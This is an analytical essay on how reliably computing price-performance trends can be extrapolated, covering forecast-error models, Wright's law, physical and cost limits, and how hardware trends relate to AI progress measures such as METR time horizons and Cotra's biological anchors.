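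Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Shocks tend to come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a further parameter, *θ*, and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors well:

- expected squared error = *K*² × *A* / (1 + *θ*²)
- *A* = −2*θ* + [1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²] × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

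Their transistor prices cover 38 years, or 37 yearly changes. The logarithm of the price fell by 0.50 a year, with a *K* of 0.24. For a ten-year forecast:

- *τ* + *τ*²/*m* = 10 + 100/37 = 12.7
- *A* = −1.26 + 2.62 × 12.7 = 32.1
- standard error = 0.24 × √(32.1 / 1.397) = 1.15

The central forecast is that a dollar will buy 148 times as many transistors (e^5). Two standard errors are 2.30 on the natural log scale, which is a factor of ten, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 1,500 times as many.

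The table repeats the calculation for memory chips and hard disks, using Farmer and Lafond's figures, and for the GPUs of 2006 to 2021. Farmer and Lafond give no *K* for GPUs, but they found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with *K* at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate. For GPUs that double in performance per dollar every 2.5 years, that gives a *K* of 0.23. The GPU intervals are rough because the formula is less accurate for short records.

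| Technology | Yearly changes in record | Gain in 10 years | 95% interval | Gain in 30 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 37 | 150 | 15 to 1,500 | 3.3 million | 26,000 to 410 million |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36 | 90 | 2 to 3,500 | 730,000 | 330 to 1.6 billion |
| Hard disks | 19 | 330 | 12 to 9,400 | 36 million | 17,000 to 75 billion |
| GPUs | 15 | 16 | 1.3 to 200 | 4,100 | 11 to 1.5 million |

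At the transistor's rate of progress, a tenfold forecasting error equals about five years. The interval around a 30-year forecast extends 125-fold in each direction, or about ten years of progress. For GPUs, which improve more slowly and have a shorter record, the same interval extends about 21 years in each direction.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past data. From each date in turn, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors in these 6,391 forecasts had about the spread that the model predicted. Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no clear bias. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of their records were long enough to test this.

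Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the length tested most closely. They also did better in the two backtests of computing. Nordhaus's average rate for 1945–85 predicts a 38-fold gain by 1995, which is 44 times too low, compared with nearly 200 times for a shorter record. His average for 1945–2005 predicts about a 110-fold gain by 2015, which is 14 times too high for CPUs and 4 times too high for GPUs.

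The intervals may still be too narrow for computing. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies but dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. Someone forecasting before those records were complete could not have known which technologies to drop. The model also has no separate term for a lasting change in the rate of progress. With ten years of data and a *K* as large as that of memory chips, it allows an error of about 90-fold in either direction after ten years, but the forecast from 1985 missed by about 180-fold.

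### Why a close fit gives false confidence

Epoch AI's regression on 470 GPUs gave a doubling time between 2.24 and 2.72 years, with 95 percent confidence. Over ten years, that range amounts to a gain of 13-fold to 22-fold. Modeling the trend as a random walk gives a much wider interval for the same chips, from 1.3-fold to 200-fold.

The regression interval is narrow because it treats the 470 chips as independent evidence about the slope. But chips released in the same year share manufacturing technology, memory prices and competition between sellers. More chips from the same years would make the estimate of the past trend more precise, but they wouldn't extend the period it covers. The interval also describes only the slope of the past trend, so it leaves out future shocks.

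Some analysts instead base the interval on how far past data lie from the line. Earlier studies cited by Farmer and Lafond found that this also makes the interval too narrow. A regression chooses the line that makes those distances as small as possible, so future data tend to lie farther from it.

The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) fitted four curves to six long records of storage, communication and computing speed, with and without cost taken into account. A single exponential fitted significantly worse than curves that bend upward, so the data support long-run acceleration. However, an exponential with one break in its slope fitted about as well as a smoothly accelerating curve, and Kurzweil's double exponential usually ranked slightly behind both.

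One of the curves that fit the data well reaches infinity at a finite date, which no machine can do. Like the alternatives to Kurzweil's formula, the curves are close together within the data but "diverge wildly" when extended a few decades.

### Does progress follow time or production?

A trend line uses the calendar to predict cost, although the passing of time doesn't make anything cheaper. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different relationship, now called Wright's law, in which cost depends on how many units the industry has ever made:

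cost = *B* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

Each doubling of cumulative production then lowers the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that companies learn by making things.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a simple exponential in time was close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Forecast accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the law.

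The two leading laws performed about equally well because production of most technologies grew exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 30 percent, cost falls 30 percent every two years, and both laws describe that decline equally well.

Wright's law and a time trend give different forecasts when production changes abruptly. In this example, both predict a sixfold fall in cost after ten years of steady growth. If a surge in spending made cumulative production double every year instead, Wright's law would predict a 35-fold fall. If yearly production stopped growing, it would predict only a twofold fall. The time trend would predict a sixfold fall in all three cases.

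Quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Under Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, costs should now be falling faster, at least if AI chips count as a separate product. If the relevant total is everything the chip industry has ever made, the boom has added proportionally much less to it. Wright's law does not specify which total to use.

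*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) derives the expected forecast error for Wright's law. If production grows at a constant rate, the error is the same as for a time trend. If the growth rate then doubles, the part of the squared error that comes from the estimated slope quadruples. Wright's law is therefore least certain where its forecast differs most from a time trend. The paper's tests also assumed that future production was known, whereas a real forecaster has to predict it.

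It's also hard to tell whether production lowers costs or low costs increase production, because people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. Data from the Second World War partly separates the two effects, since military demand depended mainly on the war and not on prices. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) found that production experience and progress over time contributed roughly equally to the fall in wartime costs. If the same is true of AI chips, heavy spending will speed up progress, but by less than Wright's law alone suggests.

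### Limits on energy and size

Physical limits can end a trend, but many apply to only one design. When Dennard scaling ended, for example, progress mostly shifted to multicore chips and GPUs rather than stopping.

The most general limit on energy is Landauer's limit, under which erasing one bit at room temperature (300 kelvin) takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Nvidia's GB300 uses about 1.4 × 10^−13 joules per operation at its peak 4-bit speed, counting its share of a cluster's power. That is enough energy to erase about 49 million bits at Landauer's minimum. An operation probably erases far fewer, so the GB300 is still far from this limit.

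Present chip technology will reach its own limit much sooner. Nearly all chips use CMOS, a way of building circuits from pairs of transistors that switch in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, puts the maximum for CMOS at about 5 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The GB300 cluster performs about 7 × 10^12, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about 700, or 9.5 doublings. The estimated maximum is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, so the range is roughly 7 to 12 doublings.

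Even at that maximum, each operation would use as much energy as erasing 70,000 bits at Landauer's minimum. A different technology could therefore in principle continue the trend, but a trend line can't show whether one will be ready when CMOS reaches its limit.

Transistors also cannot shrink below the size of atoms. Silicon atoms form a pattern that repeats about every 0.54 nanometres, so a part 10 nanometres wide spans about 18 repeats. Halving a transistor's area each generation shrinks its width by a factor of 1.4, so after about eight generations that part would be one repeat wide. Engineers would have to stop before then, because a transistor needs more than a few atoms to work reliably.

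Even if transistors stopped shrinking, price-performance could still improve through cheaper manufacturing, stacked layers of circuits or more specialised designs. According to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the history of transistor performance is compatible with S-curves, so progress may slow gradually as a technology matures instead of stopping abruptly.

### A ceiling on operations per dollar

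GATE turns the energy limit into a ceiling on price-performance. It measures hardware by the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth can perform, and starts from the H100 at about 10^18. Epoch AI calculates the maximum as follows:

- Electricity falls from about 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules.
- At 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, that dollar of electricity pays for about 10^24 operations.
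- Spread over a hardware life of ten years, that is 10^23 operations per year per dollar.

At that ceiling, a chip would cost about as much as the electricity it uses in its lifetime, so making the chip cheaper could at most halve the total cost of an operation. If chips became cheaper still, energy would replace hardware as the main cost. The ceiling is not a physical limit on how cheap a chip can be.

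The ceiling of 10^23 is 100,000 times the starting figure of 10^18, or about 17 doublings. But the starting figure is for 16-bit operations and the ceiling is for 4-bit ones. By Epoch AI's own estimate, the CMOS limit is about 17 times lower at 16 bits, so part of the apparent room for progress comes only from the change in number format.

| Assumptions | Ceiling (operations per year per dollar) | Doublings from 10^18 | Years, doubling in 2.2 years |
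|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's default | 10^23 | 16.6 | 37 |
| 16-bit operations | 6 × 10^21 | 12.6 | 28 |
| 16-bit, electricity at 10 cents | 6 × 10^20 | 9.2 | 20 |
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 10^21 | 10.0 | 22 |
| High end of Epoch AI's range | 10^25 | 23.3 | 51 |

Some of these doublings have already happened. The average AI chip bought in late 2025 delivered about 2.8 × 10^18 16-bit operations per year per dollar, 1.5 doublings above the starting point.

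In the model, progress slows long before it reaches the ceiling. The growth rate is proportional to the share of doublings that remain, so it has halved once half of them are gone. If price-performance would otherwise double every 2.2 years, the default ceiling makes little difference over ten years, cutting the gain from 23-fold to 16-fold. Over 30 years, it cuts the gain from about 13,000-fold to 630-fold, so a forecast that leaves it out could be 20 times too high.

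The model also limits the world's total computation, because the energy computers use ends up as heat. Epoch AI sets this limit at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, assuming that computers use energy equal to 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is about 60 billion times what a cluster like Colossus could do in a year at peak output, so other limits will probably matter first.

### Rising research and factory costs

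Rising research costs can slow a trend well before physical limits end it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) uses Moore's law as its leading example of falling research productivity. Doubling the density of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity is falling by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

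The smooth line on the chart therefore doesn't show how steeply research effort has risen. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce as large as that of the early 1970s would now need about 36 years to achieve a doubling that took two years then. This is also evidence against Kurzweil's equations, in which new knowledge about computers never gets harder to find.

GATE includes the same effect. Before the ceiling is taken into account, hardware efficiency *H* grows at the rate:

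growth rate = constant × *H*^(−0.077) × (research spending)^0.14

The first exponent means that progress gets harder as hardware improves. After a 1,000-fold improvement, or ten doublings, a fixed research budget would produce growth about 40 percent slower than at the start. To keep growth constant, spending would have to rise 44-fold. Starting from the $100 billion a year that Epoch AI assumes, that is $4.4 trillion a year, or 4 percent of today's world output. Extending the trend in a straight line for 20 years or more therefore assumes that research spending keeps rising, though the exponents are very uncertain and AI systems could eventually do some of the research more cheaply.

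Chip factories have also become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues' 2011 study quotes a 2004 estimate by the investor Steve Jurvetson that their cost doubles every three years. At that rate, a factory costs ten times as much after one decade and about 1,000 times as much after three decades.

More expensive factories do not necessarily mean more expensive transistors. If the cost of a factory rises fourfold in six years while the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years, each chip will have eight times as many transistors at the end of that period. A new factory that made the same number of chips would then cost half as much to build per transistor. The difficulty is selling enough chips to pay for the factory. If the market grows more slowly than the cost of a factory, fewer companies can afford to build one, and those that can may wait longer between generations.

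### Shortages

The shortages that raised memory prices and the cost of renting chips in 2026 came from limits on how quickly the industry can expand, which are separate from limits on how far chips can still improve.

Supply takes time to catch up. A study of 635 chip factories that Epoch AI cites found that they took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. GATE represents the cost of hurrying with a formula in which rapid expansion becomes much more expensive. With its default values:

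- Installing new computing capacity equal to 10 percent of the existing stock in a year costs about a third more per unit than a very slow expansion would.
- Installing 50 percent costs nearly four times as much per unit.
- Installing 100 percent costs ten times as much per unit.

Epoch AI chose these values by judgement, so they mainly illustrate why a sudden rise in demand can push up the price of computation even while the technology improves. The added demand also pushes the price down through Wright's law, but more slowly, because companies have to make the extra chips before they can learn from making them.

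A forecaster then has to decide whether to start from the high price, as the random-walk model does, or from the old trend line, as a regression does. Starting from the high price assumes the increase is permanent, while starting from the trend line assumes it is temporary. The regression will be more accurate if new factories bring prices down within a few years, and the random walk will be more accurate if demand keeps growing faster than supply.

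A shortage of electricity also leads operators to choose chips that do more operations per joule, even at a higher price. Growth in performance per dollar may then slow while performance per watt keeps rising as fast as before.

### Horizons that have earned trust

Extrapolation is a reasonable method for the next five years. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a five-year forecast for transistors a 95 percent interval of about 4.5-fold in each direction, or three years of progress. The physical limits hardly matter over so short a period, but shortages and sellers' margins can have a large effect, so a forecaster should start from the prices buyers pay now.

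The evidence is good for forecasts of up to about ten years. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts showed no clear bias ten years ahead, and their interval for transistors at that point runs from a tenth of the predicted value to ten times it. Forecasts for computing based on a decade or less of data did worse, with errors of between 11-fold and nearly 200-fold. Averaging over a longer record improved the forecasts in both backtests, so there is reason to be wary of extending a rate from only the last few years, such as Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent growth since 2023.

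Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts up to 20 years ahead. At that horizon, the interval for GPUs runs from about a 4-fold gain to an 18,000-fold gain. That can still rule out a claim that needs a millionfold gain by the 2040s, but it is too wide to be used to predict the year a given gain will be reached.

Beyond 30 years, the result depends more on the calculation's assumptions than on evidence about computers. The GPU record covers half that time, and the energy ceiling and the cost of research both become significant enough to change the answer. Farmer and Lafond suggest that even for computing, where the records are longest, a constant exponential may be a fair approximation only over spans of 50 years or less. The projected 51 years until $1,000 buys 10^21 operations per second exceeds that span, as does the 58-year horizon of Kurzweil's 2001 forecasts.

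## From cheaper computation to more capable AI

Hardware prices are only one of the things that determine how much computation goes into an AI system. For a single training run:

computation used = spending × price-performance × time in use × utilisation

Spending is the price of the hardware, and utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the program reaches. By March 2025, xAI had expanded its Colossus cluster to about $7 billion of hardware with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second, or 29 billion per dollar. Ninety days of training at 40 percent of peak would use:

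$7 billion × 2.9 × 10^10 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations

The program matters too. If a new training method reaches the same result with half as many operations, its algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and the same chips achieve twice as much:

effective computation = computation used × algorithmic efficiency

A forecaster who knows only the trend in price-performance therefore knows one factor out of five.

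### Where the growth came from

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they started running, between 2019 and early 2025. The speed of these 57 at 16-bit precision grew 2.5-fold a year, and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Speed per dollar therefore grew only about 1.3-fold a year (2.5 / 1.9), doubling every 2.5 years. On a logarithmic scale, 70 percent of the growth in speed came from higher spending.

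The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Since total cost grew 1.9-fold a year, the cost per chip rose about 19 percent a year, which was slower than the growth in chip speed.

The figure of 1.3 is less certain than the two growth rates behind it. Many of the costs are estimates, and Pilz and colleagues expect 10 percent of them to be wrong by more than a factor of three. The gain is also much smaller when only the fastest systems of 2019 and 2025 are compared. Colossus, the 2025 system, was over 50 times as fast as Summit, a US government machine, but cost 35 times as much, so speed per dollar rose by only about half in six years. Governments often get large discounts, which may have made Summit unusually good value.

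The computation used in the largest training runs grew even faster than the supercomputers did, at 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. This is because company-owned systems, rated in whichever number format was fastest, sped up 3-fold a year, and training runs became 1.4 times longer each year, which together give 4.2-fold growth.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
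|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 1.9 | 45% |
| Price-performance at 16-bit precision | 1.3 | 19% |
| Counting only company systems, in their fastest format | 1.2 | 13% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 23% |
| All together | 4.2 | 100% |

The breakdown is approximate because it combines trends from slightly different groups of machines. It also assumes that utilisation stayed constant; the study uses 40 percent. Even so, price-performance accounts for only about a fifth of the growth.

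Companies could also have trained larger models on hardware they already had. Throughout the period, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

If the trends continue, the leading system of mid-2030 will cost $200 billion and perform 2 × 10^22 operations per second. It will be 100 times as fast as Colossus and cost about 29 times as much, with better price-performance accounting for the remaining factor of 3.5. It will also need 9 gigawatts of power, and the extrapolation does not show whether anyone can supply that much.

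By 2026, AI companies were also spending heavily on running models to help with their research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September. Tracking only training runs would miss this computation.

### The price of a benchmark result

Researchers usually measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation a newer program needs to match an old result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year.

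Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, looked at the cost of using models instead. AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. The researchers took the lowest token prices that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had listed between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions, AIME of competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified of repairs to real software. They then fitted:

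log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score *p* is ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], which accounts for the 100 percent limit on scores. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price changes at a fixed score. The main estimate excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, adjusted for hardware |
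|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | Too few models | – |

The abstract rounds these results to a 5- to 10-fold fall in price per year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified is so wide that the price for that benchmark may not have fallen at all.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. This makes the prices of open-weight models a better guide to technical progress. On AIME, prices for all models fell 2.5 times as fast per year as prices for open-weight models, possibly because profit margins shrank.

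The hardware adjustment contains a small mistake. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each yearly factor by 0.7, assuming that the cost of computation fell 30 percent a year. But the Epoch AI figure they used is a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23 percent. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5 for GPQA-Diamond and 3.6 for AIME. Using Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 49 percent reduces both to about 3.1. At either rate, software improved roughly threefold a year, as much as hardware improves in about four years at 30 percent.

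The choice of models matters much more. When the regression includes open-weight models that were never good value, the GPQA-Diamond price falls only 1.2-fold a year, a slower decline than cheaper hardware alone should produce. The required score matters too, since prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Even so, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and wrote out much longer chains of reasoning. Among the best-value models, about half of the improvement on GPQA-Diamond disappears once the regression holds the price of running the benchmark constant, so much of the progress on that test came from spending more per question.

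### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times skilled people on most of the tasks. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work rather than the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

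In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and found doubling times of 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. By November, public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year.

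The doubling time of METR's time horizon is better established than the length of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the calculation to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the January set, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had done them.

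Increasing task length by the same multiple can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with clear instructions and a program can check the answers. At OpenAI, AI agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore several times shorter there than METR's 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap at 80 percent success, where the task length is about 16 minutes at OpenAI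 and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well can be much faster.

### Three rates that answer different questions

| Measure | Yearly change | What stays fixed | What is free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.3- to 1.5-fold rise | One operation | Chip designs and prices |
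| Price of a benchmark result | 5- to 10-fold fall | The score | Chips, software and sellers' margins |
| Length of tasks AI completes | About 10-fold rise | A 50 percent success rate | Chips, software and the money spent on training and use |

Hardware price-performance grows the slowest of the three measures because it leaves out software. The price of a benchmark result includes software, but it only covers something AI could already do. Time horizons track new abilities, but they don't limit how much a company may spend to achieve them.

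The similar numbers in the last two rows are a coincidence. A tenfold fall in price means the same thing for any product, but nobody has shown that a model with a tenfold longer time horizon is ten times as capable. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units that represent equal amounts of improvement, so claims that capability itself is growing exponentially lack a proper scale.

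### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy uses hardware prices and estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when a developer could first afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is the fullest attempt at such a forecast.

She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Since nobody knew, she took several reference points from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

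| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 operations | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, learning from hours or days at a time | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, learning from weeks or years at a time | 15% |
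| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, about 10^41 operations | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covered the chance that none of these amounts would be enough.

The lifetime anchor multiplies a brain estimate of 10^15 operations per second, in line with Carlsmith's work, by the billion seconds in about 30 years. For the neural-network anchors, she assumed that the AI would need about ten times as many operations per second as the brain:

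training computation = operations per second × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The number of examples comes from trends in machine learning, where larger networks need more of them. The seconds per example, which she called the horizon length, are how long the system must act before its performance can be judged. This differs from METR's time horizon. The horizon length varies by a factor of about a million, or 20 doublings, between the short and long versions, and measurements of the brain or of hardware could not narrow that range.

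Next she projected how much computation a developer could afford. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020 and that this number would double every 2.5 years, levelling off once it had grown about a millionfold. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it hit 1 percent of US output. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years. The example below calculates the result for the year 2050, using a halving time of three years and ignoring the levelling off.

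| Input | Starting value | Value in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 10^17 in 2020 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Largest training budget | $1 billion in 2025 | About $500 billion |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 in 2020 | About 1,000 |
| Affordable training, in 2020-equivalent operations | – | 2 × 10^35 |

The probability of transformative AI by 2050 is then roughly the share of Cotra's weighted distribution below 2 × 10^35. Her median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s, and she considered medians from 2040 to 2080 reasonable.

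### Objections and revisions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, criticized the use of brain comparisons to forecast AI in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems work so differently that the amount of computation one uses is almost no guide to how much the other needs. In his view, the amount AI needs depends on what researchers know, and a single discovery could reduce it enormously. He pointed out that Moravec had used a brain comparison in 1988 to predict humanlike machines by about 2010.

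Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. Cotra's model did include better algorithms, but only as a steady trend. She had also acknowledged that her probabilities could be too high for early years, because affordable computation might not be enough by itself, and too low for later years, because developers might find a cheaper route. These replies are a better defense of the wide range of dates than of the median.

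In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, which is a lower bar than before, and she put more weight on short horizons.

Cotra's hardware assumption has held up well. Her 2.5-year doubling time matches both Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs and the supercomputer data. But she assumed that algorithms would improve much too slowly, if the estimate by Ho and colleagues is close to right. Replacing her three-year halving time with eight months in the example above brings 2 × 10^35 within reach in 2034 instead of 2050. By comparison, lengthening the hardware doubling time from 2.5 to 3.7 years delays the date by only about six years. The calculation for 2034 assumes that algorithms can improve two-millionfold without reaching a limit, and Cotra did not allow for that.

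Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He found that most of the report's premises had held up but that its forecast date was far too late, largely because algorithms had improved faster than Cotra expected.

Cotra now works at METR and has repeatedly found her forecasts too cautious. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above the old trend. Within two months she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and by November METR had measured 27 hours. That month Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted her as saying that some evidence, read naively, points to extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said the debate urgently needed more and better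 evidence.

### Is cheap hardware enough?

In 2022, Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, more than the lifetime anchor requires, but PaLM could not do most of a person's work. Reaching the anchor is therefore not enough to produce human-level AI. Colossus, running at 40 percent of its 2025 peak, can perform 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours.

AI systems have since become far more capable, but unevenly, and nobody could have predicted from a total of operations which abilities would come first. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 percent when launching them, and 25 percent when writing code for the systems that serve its models. All three figures come from the same generation of hardware.

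Hardware is necessary but not sufficient, as Kurzweil accepted. Cheap computation still helps, because many more people can try out ideas, and a method that nobody could afford to test in 2010 may now take only an afternoon.

### Must AI slow down when hardware does?

Worse trends in computing prices have not so far meant slower AI progress either. Measured in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, GPU price-performance improved more slowly after 2015, yet training computation grew about fourfold a year from 2018 to 2024. In 2026, AI chips became more expensive to rent while METR's time horizons grew faster than before.

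METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a more direct test. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up, and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of it by October 2026.

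Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Either way, cheaper chips were not the cause. The index may also overstate how broad the gains are, since Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

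An economic model gives one reason why hardware might matter less than people expect. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat AI research as the product of computing resources *K* and researchers' labour *L*:

output = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

*A* stands for productivity. The exponents come from the share of research organisations' output that goes to payroll, about 80 percent. Doubling the computing resources then raises output by only 15 percent, so if computing doubles every two years, research output doubles every ten. AI papers and patents did grow at about that pace over the long run, but benchmark performance doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. The model also fits the field less well today than in the past, because a payroll share of 80 percent does not describe a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips.

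Slower hardware progress will matter more once spending stops growing so fast. If the cost of the leading system kept growing 1.9-fold a year, it would rise from $7 billion in 2025 to about $4 trillion in 2035, and training runs cannot keep getting longer either. If spending and training time both levelled off, growth in training computation would fall from 4.2-fold a year towards the 1.3-fold that comes from better price-performance.

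Progress in algorithms might then slow as well. Some methods show their advantage only at large scale, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that progress could be much slower if developers could no longer increase the scale of training. He adds that a doubling in the pace of research, achieved mostly through extra AI labour, rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computation would prevent research from speeding up. A shortage could still slow research later.

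### What a hardware trend can forecast

Price-performance is most useful for estimating what it will cost to repeat something that AI developers have already done. The program and the number of operations are known, so such an estimate does not have the largest uncertainties of a forecast like Cotra's. If price-performance keeps doubling every 2.5 years, hardware as fast as the Colossus of 2025 will cost about $440 million in 2035 instead of $7 billion, a price that many more companies, universities and governments could afford.

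This estimate is deliberately cautious, because it assumes no improvement in software. If algorithms also improve 2.8-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $150,000 in five years, compared with $25 million from better hardware alone. The hardware-only estimate therefore gives something close to the latest date at which a dangerous ability could spread beyond the few companies that have it, unless chips become scarcer or governments restrict them.

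Price-performance also helps to predict how widely people will use a given system. The $2,400 of AI that the median OpenAI researcher used each day would cost about $650 in five years if only hardware improved, at 30 percent a year. If the price of a fixed result kept falling 5-fold a year, it would cost less than a dollar. Both estimates are for work that AI can already do. The researcher will probably be using a newer and more expensive model by then, and we can't tell from a hardware trend what that model will be able to do.
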